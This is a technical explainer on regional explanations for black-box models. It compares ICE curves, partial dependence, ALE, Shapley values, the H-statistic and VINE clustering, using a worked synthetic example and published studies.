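# Regional explanations of black-box models: finding groups of observations that a model treats alike

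## What regional explanations are and why averages can mislead

A model that predicts hourly bike rentals learns a different effect of the hour for working days than for days off. A curve that averages the effect over all days hides this difference.

Regional explanations are a response to this problem from interpretable machine learning, the field that tries to make prediction models understandable. They explain black-box models, which are fitted models, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, that an analyst examines only through their inputs and outputs. The model's input variables (hour, temperature, type of day) are called features, and each row of data, here one hour on one date, is called an observation.

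A local explanation describes how the features affect the prediction for one observation. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, gives an example from daily bike rentals: on one day, a temperature of 75 degrees raised ridership by 60 over the average. That may be exactly right for that day, but we can't infer from it what temperature does on another day. A global explanation is one description of the model's behaviour over all the data, usually an average of local ones. "Warm weather increases ridership" is a global explanation, and it may be false for days of pouring rain. A regional explanation is between the two in scope. The analyst computes it from only the observations in one region, a part of the input space such as "weekends". In Britton's example, temperature increases ridership at weekends and matters less on weekdays.

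The reason averages go wrong is usually a feature interaction, which means that the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. Hour and type of day interact in the bike model. A feature xj takes part in no interaction when the prediction function f splits into two separate pieces:

f(x) = h(xj) + r(all the other features)

If that holds, moving xj from one value to another changes every observation's prediction by the same amount, and averaging loses nothing. If it doesn't hold, the average effect may describe only some of the observations, or none. Treating an average effect as if it held for every observation is called aggregation bias. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023), which uses the bike data as its opening example, points out that this matters most when a model has learned a bias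 from its training data. Local explanations could reveal the bias, but averaging them would hide it again.

### A small example with a known answer

Herbinger and colleagues also use an artificial example that is simple enough to check by hand. Three features, x1, x2 and x3, vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is

y = 3·x1 + x3 when x3 is above 0

y = −3·x1 + x3 otherwise

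plus a little random noise. The feature x2 does nothing. Herbinger and colleagues drew 500 observations, fitted a small neural network to them, and found that it accounted for 94% of the variance in fresh data. The network learned the rule well, so the formula itself can stand in for the model f in the arithmetic below.

Every observation in this example has a slope of 3 or −3 in x1, so none has a slope near zero. About half the slopes have each sign, since x3 is above 0 about half the time.

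### ICE curves and partial dependence

The most direct way to see those slopes is to take one observation, change x1 while holding everything else fixed, and record what the model predicts. The result is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced. Write restᵢ for all the features of observation i other than the one under study. Then

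ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, restᵢ)

The ICE curve for x1 is the rising line 3v + 0.4 for an observation with x3 = 0.4 and the falling line −3v − 0.4 for one with x3 = −0.4.

Partial dependence (PD), which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is the average of all these curves:

PD(v) = (1/n) · [f(v, rest₁) + f(v, rest₂) + … + f(v, restₙ)]

In the example, half the lines rise with slope 3, half fall with slope −3, and the x3 terms average to zero, so PD(v) = 0 for every v. The term containing x1 produces nine tenths of the variance of the noise-free outcome (3 out of 3.33), but the plot is a flat line, which readers would naturally take to mean that x1 has no influence on the prediction.

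An earlier version of this example appears in the paper by Goldstein and colleagues. They simulated 1,000 observations in which x2 had a slope of about 5 or −5, depending on the sign of x3, and fitted a boosted tree model. The PD curve suggested no meaningful relationship between x2 and the response, though a scatterplot of the raw data was enough to show that there was one.

The same thing happens in real data, though less extremely. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to house prices in Boston. The PD curve for the age of the homes in a neighbourhood was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline, but some ICE curves rose and others fell. Colouring the ICE curves by the average number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

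*On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Herbinger, 2023) shows how an average can misrepresent individuals, using a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a 19-year-old woman in first class, the model predicts a 96.7% chance of survival, which falls slightly if her age is raised or lowered to that of a young girl. For a 22-year-old man in third class, the prediction is far lower at every age. It barely changes if his age is raised but increases steeply if it is lowered to that of a child. The partial dependence (PD) curve for age averages over 891 passengers, including these two, and fits many of them badly.

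If a feature does not interact with any other, its ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. These differences can clutter a plot, so analysts often shift the curves to a common level before comparing them. The variation that remains is heterogeneity, the extent to which local explanations differ from their group's average.

Apart from the problem of averaging opposite effects, ICE and PD set a feature to values that may never occur together with the rest of the observation. In Britton's example, which uses health records, the method computes predictions for children who are six feet tall. The training data contained no such children, so these predictions may be outlandish, but they still enter the average. Herbinger therefore names both interactions and extrapolation as causes of aggregation bias. Under extrapolation, ICE curves spread apart because the model is predicting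 in places without data, so widely spread curves do not by themselves prove an interaction.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, designed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid the extrapolation by averaging small changes in the prediction and then adding them up. Averaging the predictions themselves over observations whose x1 is close to v would avoid it too, but would mix up the effect of x1 with the effects of features correlated with it, much as comparing tall and short children mixes up height with age.

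Cut the range of the feature into narrow intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each observation inside an interval, compute the model's prediction at the upper edge minus its prediction at the lower edge, leaving the other features alone. Average these differences within the interval, and add up the averages from the left end to v:

ALE(v) = Σ over intervals k up to v of the mean of [f(zₖ, restᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, restᵢ)] − constant

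The mean in interval k includes only the observations in that interval, and the constant centres the curve around zero. No observation moves further than the width of its own interval, so the model makes predictions only for inputs close to observed ones. Each difference keeps the other features fixed, so their separate effects cancel.

ALE fixes the extrapolation problem but not the other cause of aggregation bias. With intervals of width 0.1, each observation in the example contributes a change of 0.3 or −0.3. Both values are about equally common in every interval, so they average out to nearly zero and the ALE curve is as flat as the PD curve. The cancellation is also harder to notice in an ALE plot because, as Herbinger notes, the plot shows only the final curve, with no equivalent of the individual ICE lines.

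In a second version of the example that Herbinger and colleagues tested, x1 and x3 rise and fall together. Most observations with a positive x1 then have a positive x3 and a slope of 3, while most with a negative x1 have a slope of −3, so the ALE curve is roughly a V. The formula for y is the same as before, but ALE now averages over a different mix of observations at each value of x1. Comparisons of PD with ALE on correlated data need to account for this.

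### Shapley values

ICE, PD and ALE describe how the prediction changes as a feature varies, while Shapley values measure how much of one particular prediction each feature accounts for. They come from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley used them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought six existing explanation methods into one class, proved that results from game theory identify a unique solution for the whole class, and named that solution SHAP values.

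Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in the set S keep the values they have for the observation and all the others vary as they do in the data. The Shapley value of feature j among p features is

φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [|S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

Suppose the observation's features are revealed one at a time in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j, and the second bracket is the change in the average prediction when j is revealed. So φⱼ is the average of this change over all orders.

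In the example, an observation with x1 = 0.5 and x3 = 0.5 has a prediction of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the average prediction over all the data is 0. We can ignore x2 because it never changes the prediction. If x1 comes first, the average prediction stays at 0, because the slope could have either sign when x3 is unknown. If x1 comes after x3, the prediction goes from 0.5 to 2, a change of 1.5. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of 0 and 1.5, which is 0.75. The same calculation gives x3 a value of 1.25, and the two values sum to 2, the difference between this prediction and the average.

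The value 0.75 is 1.5 times x1, while the true slope is 3. The slope is halved because Shapley values split the interaction between x1 and x3. Herbinger and colleagues' plots show the same effect, with SHAP slopes half as steep as the PD slopes. Both slopes are correct, but they measure different quantities.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) raises a more serious objection. It considers a model that uses x1 and x2 when x6 is negative and uses x3 and x4 when x6 is positive. For an observation with a negative x6, changing x3 does not affect the prediction, yet the Shapley value of x3 is generally not zero. It is proportional to the coefficient of x3 in the other half of the model, to the distance of x3 from its mean, and to the probability that x6 is positive. This follows from the definition, which averages over both halves of the model in every ordering where x3 comes before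 x6. The paper concludes that Shapley values are not purely local, and it's hard to disagree on this example, although that may not matter to someone who wants to compare the prediction with the average over all the data.

### Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

Later methods need a way of saying precisely how much of a feature's effect is its own and how much is shared. The tool for this is the functional ANOVA decomposition (the name comes from the analysis of variance, a related but different statistical test). It writes the prediction as a sum:

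f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xj) + Σ gⱼₖ(xj, xk) + … + a term in all features together

Here g₀ is a constant, each gⱼ is the main effect of one feature, each gⱼₖ is the part of two features' joint effect that their main effects cannot explain, and so on for larger sets of features. In Herbinger's example of a bank's credit score, the main effect of age is the effect of age alone on the score. The age-and-profession term is non-zero if the effect of age differs between professions.

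Such a sum can be written in many ways, so the decomposition needs a rule. When the features are independent, the rule is that each term must average to zero over each of its own features. This puts as much as possible into the simple terms and makes the decomposition unique. Correlated features require a weaker rule and a much harder calculation. Herbinger and colleagues don't attempt that calculation; their proofs require only that a decomposition exists.

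In the decomposition of the running example, the constant and the main effect of x1 are both 0, the main effect of x3 is x3 itself, and the interaction between x1 and x3 is 3·x1 or −3·x1, depending on the sign of x3. The PD curve of x1 was flat because it plots the main effect of x1, which is 0.

Among observations with x3 above 0, the function is 3·x1 + x3. Its constant is 0.5, the main effect of x1 is 3·x1, the main effect of x3 is x3 − 0.5, and there is no interaction. Splitting the data at x3 = 0 has turned the interaction into a main effect, which an ordinary average curve can show accurately. Most methods for finding regions search for such splits automatically.

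### How a decision tree chooses a split

The usual machinery for finding the cuts is the decision tree. A tree starts with all the data and considers every rule of the form "feature z is at most t". Each rule sends some observations left and the others right. The algorithm scores a rule by how alike the observations are within the two groups, typically by the summed squared distance of each observation's value from its group's average:

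score(z, t) = Σ left (valueᵢ − left average)² + Σ right (valueᵢ − right average)²

The algorithm keeps the rule with the lowest score, then repeats the search inside each of the two groups, and so on until a stopping condition is met. This procedure, called recursive partitioning, is greedy because it picks the best split at each step without checking whether a worse one would allow a better split later.

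An ordinary tree uses the outcome as the value. To find regions for an explanation, an analyst can instead use a local explanation, such as each observation's slope in x1. Take 500 observations of the running example, half with slope 3 and half with slope −3. The average slope is 0 and each slope is 3 away from it, so the sum of squares is 500 · 9 = 4,500. Splitting on x2 leaves the sum at 4,500, since both halves are still evenly mixed. Splitting at x3 = 0.5 lowers it to 3,000, because a quarter of the observations now form a group with identical slopes while the rest remain mixed. Splitting at x3 = 0 lowers it to 0, because all the slopes within each group are then identical.

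### What counts as a regional explanation

Britton proposed the category in 2019 and defined it broadly. An explanation is regional if an algorithm identifies and succinctly describes a region where many points share a common behaviour in the model, if the explanation describes that behaviour, or both. Britton's own method, VINE, groups ICE curves by shape and aims to meet both conditions. Because one is enough, the definition also includes tools in which a user picks a subset by hand, and rules that define a region and give only a predicted value for it.

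*GRANITE* (2026) gives a stricter formal version. It divides the whole feature space into regions that do not overlap, and it computes the explanation in each region using reference data from that region alone. The choice of reference data changes the Shapley values. For the observation with x1 = 0.5 and x3 = 0.5, the Shapley value of x1 was 0.75 against all the data. Against only the observations with x3 above 0, revealing x1 moves the average prediction by 1.5 whichever feature is revealed first, so the Shapley value is 1.5, which reflects the full slope of 3.

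People group observations for other purposes too, and the resulting groups are easy to confuse with regions of similar explanations.

Observations with similar inputs can have opposite explanations. For example, two rows with x3 = 0.01 and x3 = −0.01 are nearly identical, but their slopes in x1 are 3 and −3. Amoukou and Brunel tested whether this distinction matters in practice by running their method twice, once grouping observations by how important each feature was to them and once by their raw inputs. On a simple piecewise linear model, grouping by importance identified 97% of the locally relevant features, while grouping by inputs identified 89%. On a model with curved effects, the figures were 86% and 74%. The advantage nearly disappeared on the most complicated model, which contained interactions inside the regions, where the figures were 67% and 65%.

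Similar predictions are no better a guide to which observations the model treats alike. In the running example, the points x1 = 0.5, x3 = 0.5 and x1 = −0.7, x3 = −0.1 both have a prediction of 2, but raising x1 increases the first prediction and decreases the second. A tree that groups observations by similar predictions does split at x3 = 0, but only because of the separate "+ x3" term, and the split removes just 7.5% of the variation in predictions. Without that term, no first split on any feature would reduce the variation at all, although splitting at x3 = 0 would still separate the slopes perfectly.

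Other methods find rules that guarantee an output. Anchors, a method that Britton discusses, looks for conditions under which a prediction almost certainly stays the same whatever the values of the other features. In the example, "x3 above 0 and x1 above 0.5" is such a rule, because the prediction is then always above 1.5. This rule doesn't describe the slope, and it doesn't cover other observations with equally high predictions, such as x1 = −0.9 with x3 = −0.2.

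*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) addresses that gap and also uses the term "regional explanation". Its method searches for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs such that inputs inside A lead to outputs in B and inputs outside A do not. The score for a pair of regions is the share of inputs inside A whose output lands in B, multiplied by the share of inputs outside A whose output lands outside B. The border of A is a quadratic surface, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, and the method learns both its shape and which features to use. It learns these by following gradients through the model, which requires a differentiable model and more access than a strict black box allows.

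Chen and colleagues report that their method scored highest of 18 on each of four datasets: 0.988 (mushrooms), 0.982 (loan delinquency), 0.950 (phishing websites) and 0.750 (German credit). The lead on German credit is small, 0.750 against 0.720, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.034. Their method is also trained to maximise this score, which most of the rule learners in the comparison were not designed to do.

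Even a perfect score would not guarantee that observations in A have similar explanations. In the running example, predictions are high in two opposite corners, one where x1 and x3 are both positive and one where both are negative. A single hyperbola can cover much of both corners. A user who knows that an observation lies in this A can expect a high prediction, but cannot tell whether raising x1 would increase or decrease it.

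## Choosing a local explanation and measuring how much it varies

A method that looks for regions with similar explanations must measure how much the explanations in a group differ. The distance between raw ICE curves is an imperfect measure because the curves also differ for reasons unrelated to the feature of interest, the feature whose effect the analyst wants to explain.

We can compute ICE curves for x1 at the grid points −1, 0 and 1 for four observations from the running example, with x3 = −0.8, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

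| x3 | ICE curve at −1, 0, 1 | Mean of the curve | Curve minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 2.2, −0.8, −3.8 | −0.8 | 3, 0, −3 |
| −0.2 | 2.8, −0.2, −3.2 | −0.2 | 3, 0, −3 |
| 0.3 | −2.7, 0.3, 3.3 | 0.3 | −3, 0, 3 |
| 0.9 | −2.1, 0.9, 3.9 | 0.9 | −3, 0, 3 |

The first two curves fall equally steeply, but they are 0.6 apart at every grid point because x3 also has its own effect. Subtracting each curve's mean (mean-centring) removes this difference, so only two shapes remain in the last column, one for each slope.

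### The loss and the risk

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, measured the spread of mean-centred ICE curves in two steps, and Herbinger and colleagues later extended the definition to other local explanations. Write hᵢ(v) for the local effect of the feature of interest on observation i at the value v. The loss of a region R at one grid point is the summed squared distance from the regional average:

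Loss(R, v) = Σ over observations i in R of [hᵢ(v) − average of h(v) in R]²

The risk adds up the losses over all grid points that lie inside the region:

Risk(R) = Σ over grid points v of Loss(R, v)

The four centred curves average 0 at every grid point. The loss at −1 is 3² + 3² + (−3)² + (−3)² = 36, the loss at 0 is 0, and the loss at 1 is 36, so the risk is 72. Separating the falling curves from the rising ones would reduce the risk to 0.

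The raw curves would give a risk of 76.71. The extra 4.71 comes entirely from their heights, and it can become much larger. In the model f = 3·x1 + 10·x3, x1 has the same effect on every observation, so the mean-centred risk is 0, but the raw risk of these four observations would be 471. A splitting method that minimised the raw risk would separate high predictions from low ones, and the result would look like a difference in the effect of x1.

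Another way to remove the heights is to pin all the curves together at one point. Goldstein and colleagues did this, usually at the smallest or largest observed value, so that each curve shows the cumulative change from there. In their Boston housing example, the pinned curves for the age of homes differed by up to 14% of the price range. The plot is readable, but the risk depends on where the curves are pinned. For the four curves, it is 180 if we pin them at −1 and 72 if we pin them at 0. Mean-centring gives the smallest risk that vertical shifts can achieve, so it doesn't count differences that a shift could remove.

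The size of the risk means little by itself because it grows with the number of observations and grid points. Dividing 72 by 4 · 3 gives an average squared distance of 6, which is easier to compare across datasets. The risk also depends on where the grid points are. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio warn that when a feature is highly skewed, an equally spaced grid puts many points where there are few observations. They suggest transforming the feature or placing the grid points at its quantiles.

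### Why the risk contains only interactions

Mean-centred ICE curves work because they meet a condition that Herbinger and colleagues call the local decomposability axiom. In the notation of the functional ANOVA decomposition, a local effect of feature j satisfies the axiom if

hᵢ(v) = gⱼ(v) + Σ over sets W of other features of gⱼ,W(v, values of W in observation i)

The first term is the main effect of feature j, and the others are its interactions. Terms that don't involve feature j, such as another feature's main effect, must be absent.

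If the axiom holds, the risk measures only interactions. The main effect gⱼ(v) is the same for every observation, so it cancels when we subtract the regional average. This leaves the difference between each observation's interaction terms and their average.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2, where all three features vary evenly between −1 and 1. The ICE curve for x1, evaluated at x1 = v, is v + x2 + x3 + v·x2. Subtracting the curve's mean removes x2 and x3 and leaves approximately v + v·x2. These centered curves average approximately v, because x2 averages about zero. Subtracting that average leaves the interaction, v·x2.

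If the feature of interest is also a split feature, one whose values define the borders, its ICE curves have to be centred separately within each region. Suppose we want to explain x3 in the running example and have split the data at x3 = 0. Above the border, the ICE curve for x3 is v + 1.5 when x1 = 0.5 and v − 1.5 when x1 = −0.5. The curves are parallel in this region, but centring them over the full range from −1 to 1 leaves them 3 apart, because both already average 0 over that range. Centring over the region alone turns both into v − 0.5.

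*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to analyse sampling variance. The sampling variance of a centred PD curve at v is the variance of the centred ICE curves at v divided by the number of observations, so it is zero when the feature has no interactions in the model. In a region with high risk, the average curve represents the members badly and is also harder to estimate.

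### The derivatives behind ALE

ALE averages the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the feature of interest, which are each observation's slope at a given value. A derivative satisfies the axiom without centring, because terms that don't contain the feature have a derivative of zero.

Goldstein and colleagues already plotted such derivatives, along with their standard deviation at each value. In the Boston model, the slopes for the age of homes were near zero for all observations at values below about 60. Above 60, some were positive and others negative. So the spread can also show where along a feature's range the slopes start to differ between observations.

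In practice, the method cuts the range into intervals, as ALE does, and computes each interval's loss using only the observations inside it. Suppose there are two intervals, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, and each contains two of the four observations, one with a falling curve and one with a rising curve. The prediction differences across each interval are then −3 and 3, the loss is 18 in each interval, and the risk is 36. The 36 isn't comparable with 72, because each observation now counts in one interval instead of at three grid points.

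Now suppose that both falling observations have a negative x1 and both rising ones a positive x1. Every interval then contains identical slopes, so the risk is 0 before any split. The V-shaped ALE curve fits all four observations near their own values of x1, but we cannot tell from the risk that x3 determines the slope. Correlation is rarely this strong in real data, but the stronger it is between two interacting features, the less of their interaction an ALE-based risk can measure.

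Abrupt changes in the prediction cause another difficulty. In the running example, the prediction jumps by 6·x1 as x3 passes 0. A neural network learns a steep ramp instead of a jump, so the derivatives for x3 remain large and varied near the border even after a split in exactly the right place. Herbinger and colleagues check whether the derivatives close to the border vary at least twice as much as the rest. If so, they replace those derivatives with random draws that match the mean and variance of the others in the region. This fix is practical, but part of the reported risk then comes from simulated values.

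Small groups also affect ALE more than PD. Heiß and colleagues found ALE estimates especially sensitive to sample size, and each split leaves fewer observations per interval. They also found a negligible difference in bias between effects computed on training data and on held-out data, while the larger size of the training set was an advantage.

### Shapley values

Shapley values also satisfy the axiom, but they give each feature only an equal share of the interactions it takes part in. Herren and Hahn showed in 2022 that a feature's Shapley value is its main effect, plus half of each two-way interaction, plus a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

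This is why the Shapley slopes in the running example were half as steep as the PD slopes. They stay at −1.5 and 1.5 if we split the data at x3 = 0 without recalculating the Shapley values. Squaring the distances reduces the contribution of interactions further. On the same three grid points, the risk would be 18, a quarter of 72, and a three-way interaction would contribute only a ninth of what it contributes with ICE curves.

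An observation normally has only one Shapley value per feature, computed at the feature's actual value, so it has no curve to compare with others across a grid. Herbinger and colleagues therefore plot the Shapley values against the feature's values and fit a smooth curve through all the points in a region. The risk is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and this curve.

They tested whether the discount affects the regions. In simulated data with five features, the slope of x1 depended first on x3, then on x4 or x5, and in one branch also on x2. They drew 1,000 observations, fitted a boosted tree model, and repeated this 30 times. Every version of the method split first on x3. A second level of splits followed in about 90% of the runs with ICE curves, ALE derivatives or Shapley values recalculated inside each new region, but in only 10% with the original Shapley values.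 The correct number of regions was five, and the median number found was five with ICE curves and with recalculated Shapley values, two with the original Shapley values, and seven with ALE. ALE uses differences across narrow intervals, which may pick up small irregularities in the fitted model. That would explain its extra splits.

Recalculation works because splitting turns interactions into main effects, which Shapley values count in full. If no interactions remain, the regional Shapley curve is identical to the mean-centred regional PD curve, at least when the Shapley values are computed by varying the missing features independently of the known ones. Recalculating at every split therefore takes a lot of computation to produce a final curve that the analyst could have got from PD. Reusing the original Shapley values takes less computation, but they are a poor choice for finding interactions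 among more than two features.

### What correlated features do to each choice

All three explanations can involve some extrapolation when features are correlated. In the correlated version of the running example, x1 equals x3 plus a small random term with a standard deviation of 0.25. The ICE curve of an observation with x3 = 0.9 runs down to x1 = −1, which is 7.6 standard deviations below the expected value of 0.9. The formula gives −2.1 there, but the network's training data included no similar case, so its prediction could be almost anything.

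Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, measured how bad such predictions can be. The data came from a linear formula with an interaction between two features, and the models included two random forests. The first forest had one randomly chosen feature available at each split, and the second had both. When the features had a correlation of −0.9, each forest explained 95.3% of the variance in its training data. Over a grid covering the whole input space, including the empty corners, the mean squared error was 336 for the first forest and 133 for the second. When the features were uncorrelated, the errors were 84 and 32. The training data could not be used to tell which forest to trust in the corners, but ICE curves pass through the corners and the risk includes every point on them.

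This helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio proved that correlation between the feature of interest and the others does not influence their splitting procedure, because the loss contains no covariance term. Yet in a later experiment by Herbinger and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.9, splitting on a neural network's ICE curves began with the wrong feature in 30% of the runs. The proof takes the model's predictions as given, so if they are erratic in regions without data, the risk reflects that erratic behaviour.

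ALE derivatives avoid most of this problem, but Grömping considers ALE conceptually flawed when features are both correlated and interacting. In the linear formula, the PD curve for the second feature should be a line with slope 0.5 regardless of the correlation. The slope of the ALE curve should fall from 0.86 to 0.14 between the values 40 and 60 when the correlation is −0.9, and rise from 0.14 to 0.86 when it is 0.9. Apley replies that nobody should expect the main effect to exclude an interaction with a correlated feature.

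The choice between PD and ALE matters less for regional explanations than for global ones. Without interactions, PD and ALE estimate the same effect even if features are correlated, so they should agree, apart from estimation error, in a region where the search has removed the interactions. The choice matters more during the search, while interactions remain. If features are strongly correlated, ICE curves can show differences that come from extrapolation, while ALE can miss real differences. In practice, extrapolation looks like the greater problem for flexible models, so ALE seems the safer input for them.

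Shapley values can also rely on unrealistic combinations of feature values, but this is harder to see in a plot. Each point sits at the feature's observed value, while the averages behind it may include many such combinations. A conditional version uses only combinations that are plausible given the known values, but it requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is difficult with many features. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, point out that conditional versions can also substantially understate the importance of correlated features. They propose importance scores based on ALE to avoid both the unrealistic combinations and this understatement.

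Another method, from Grömping, divides the observations into groups by a correlated feature and draws each group's PD curve only over the range of values found in that group. In data on 392 car models, engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90. Predicted fuel economy fell steeply with displacement among the cars with the least horsepower and hardly at all among those with the most. These curves are regional explanations with borders chosen by hand, and they leave out most of the impossible combinations of displacement and horsepower.

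### The H-statistic

Before anyone computed regions, analysts had a score for the strength of an interaction. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, reasoned that if two features don't interact, their joint PD function is the sum of their separate PD functions. With all PD functions centred at zero, the H-statistic measures the departure from that sum:

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

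H² is the share of the joint effect's variance that the separate effects do not capture. A second version measures how much one feature interacts with all the others combined, using the full prediction function in place of the joint PD. In the running example, H² for x1 and x3 is 3/3.33, or 0.9.

The denominator includes main effects, so the score can change when the interaction does not. If the separate effect of x3 were 10·x3 instead of x3, H² would drop to 0.08, while the mean-centred risk of the four observations would still be 72. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio showed that this can distort rankings. In one simulation with small main effects, two interactions both scored close to 1 on average, although one was twice as strong as the other. Friedman and Popescu had anticipated part of the problem. To find influential interactions, they suggested dividing by the variance of the whole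 prediction function, which is the same for every pair.

Features that have almost no effect cause the opposite error, because dividing one tiny number by another can give a large result. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports strong false interactions among noise features in simulated data, most of which disappeared without the division. The same problem may explain why, in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), the H-statistic missed the true interaction and was highest for two pairs of irrelevant features.

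Dropping the denominator doesn't stop correlated features from producing false interactions. The H-statistic is still computed from PD functions, which extrapolate when features are correlated. The fitted model can also contain an interaction that doesn't exist in the world. Friedman and Popescu explain that a model can imitate a curved effect of one feature by combining it with a correlated feature, and may still predict very well. The risk shares this second problem because it measures interactions in the fitted model.

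There is no agreed value at which an interaction counts as strong, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that the score can exceed 1. Friedman and Popescu therefore estimate which scores occur by chance. They fit a model without interactions, shuffle its errors among the observations, and add them back to its predictions to create artificial outcomes. They repeat this to create many datasets, refit the full model to each, and compare the real score with the resulting range. The drawback is the number of refits.

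Even a reliable score would not show which observations differ or how. The model f = 5.2·x1·x3 + x3, with the same independent features, also has an interaction variance of 3 and an H² of 0.9. In the original model, a single border at x3 = 0 leaves only parallel curves on each side. In this second model, the slope of x1 changes gradually from −5.2 to 5.2 as x3 increases, so any finite number of regions leaves some variation inside them. The individual curves show this difference, which is why methods for finding regions start from the curves and not from the score.

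## Clustering observations by their explanations: VINE, CohEx and R-LOCO

Once every observation has a local explanation, an analyst can use a clustering algorithm to group observations with similar explanations. The simplest version uses only the explanations, not the inputs, so the groups can follow the model's behaviour. The analyst then has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

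### Grouping ICE curves by their slopes

Britton's VINE (Visual Interaction Effects) clusters observations by their ICE curves, one feature at a time. It computes the curves at quantiles of the feature, takes the slopes between neighbouring grid points, and treats two curves as similar if their slopes are similar. Like mean-centring, this ignores the heights of the curves. Britton also tried using the distance between the raw curves, but the groups looked plainly wrong.

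The clustering starts with each curve in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until a chosen number remains. It compares every pair of curves, so doubling the number of observations quadruples the work. Above 50,000 rows, Britton expects a run to take at least several minutes.

VINE next looks for a rule that describes each cluster. It trains a single-split decision tree to tell the cluster's members from all other observations. The tree uses the split that most reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed members and non-members are on each side.

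Finally, VINE merges clusters with nearly the same rule. Two rules count as nearly the same if they use the same feature, point in the same direction, and have thresholds no more than 5% of the range apart. (The published formula uses the range of the plotted feature, though the range of the feature in the rule would make more sense.)

In the running example, the four ICE curves for x1 have slopes of −3, −3, 3 and 3. Two clusters separate them perfectly, and any threshold on x3 between −0.2 and 0.3 describes the split. If we asked for five clusters of all 500 observations, the algorithm would have to split the two real groups using small irregularities in the fitted network. Most of the resulting clusters would probably get a rule close to x3 = 0, and merging would restore the two groups. Britton added the merging step because early versions of the tool often produced such duplicate clusters.

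In the bike data, VINE separates working days, when the effect of the hour has two rush-hour peaks, from weekends and holidays, when ridership rises more steadily. The user doesn't have to suspect beforehand that the type of day matters. For the "feels like" temperature, VINE finds three groups. In the late afternoon and evening, ridership rises steeply around 75 degrees. In the morning and early afternoon, it stays mostly flat until the weather is very hot. In winter, it peaks especially high and at a lower temperature. A winter evening fits the rules for two of these groups, which have different curves.

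Another cluster from the bike data came from extrapolation. The model predicted unusually low ridership for spring rows when VINE set their month to July or later, a combination that can't occur. Britton presents this as a success for debugging, since it shows that season and month are largely redundant. I agree, but only if the reader already knows which months fall in spring. With less familiar features, the same cluster would look like a real interaction.

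### How well VINE's groups describe the model

Britton tested VINE on three boosted tree models, which predicted disease severity for 442 diabetes patients, house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, and 17,379 hourly bike rental counts. Britton fitted and explained each model on the same data, with no test set, because the model was of more interest than the data. This is reasonable if the aim is only to describe what a fitted model does. However, the reported r² values (0.907 to 0.987) are weak evidence of how well the models would predict new data, and some of the interactions VINE found may come from overfitting to noise.

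Britton tested whether a single-split tree can find a plausible rule for any group, even a random one. For each feature, Britton made five clusters, compared each cluster's members with the observations that satisfied its rule, and repeated the comparison with random clusters. The rules were far more accurate for the real clusters. This test is easy to pass, since the members of a random cluster have nothing in common for a rule to describe.

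Another test compared VINE's rules with the H-statistic, which measures how strongly features interact. If VINE's rule for one feature uses another feature, the two should interact strongly. The feature in the rule was among the three strongest interactions for the explained feature in 60.5% of explanations for the diabetes data, 64.2% for Boston and 65.7% for bikes. Choosing features at random would give 30%, 23.1% and 27.3%. The figures come from a single run and would vary between runs. ICE curves and the H-statistic also extrapolate in the same way, so both could show an interaction that comes from predictions where there is no data.

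The Information Ceiling test measures how accurately someone could reproduce the model's predictions by reading the plots. For each feature, a program looks up the observation's value on the curve and notes the change from the average. It adds these changes to the mean prediction and compares the sum with the model's actual prediction. With ICE plots, the program uses the observation's own curve. With VINE, it uses the curve whose rule fits the observation, the mean of the matching curves if several rules fit, or the PD curve if none does. The score is r², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the program reproduces.

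VINE scored higher than PD on all three datasets and higher than ICE on two, but ICE scored far higher on the third, the diabetes data. It seems odd that a group's average curve would predict an observation better than the observation's own curve. Britton suspects that individual ICE curves are unstable, perhaps because of extrapolation, and that averaging smooths out the instability.

Double counting is another possible reason, and it occurs in the running example even without noise. The ICE curves for x1 and x3 each contain the whole interaction between the two features, so adding the curves counts it twice. Adding the two PD curves leaves it out. The error is the same size in both cases, so ICE and PD both score 0.1. If VINE forms two clusters for each feature, its curves for x1 contain the whole interaction but its curves for x3 contain only a rough average of it, and the score is 0.325.

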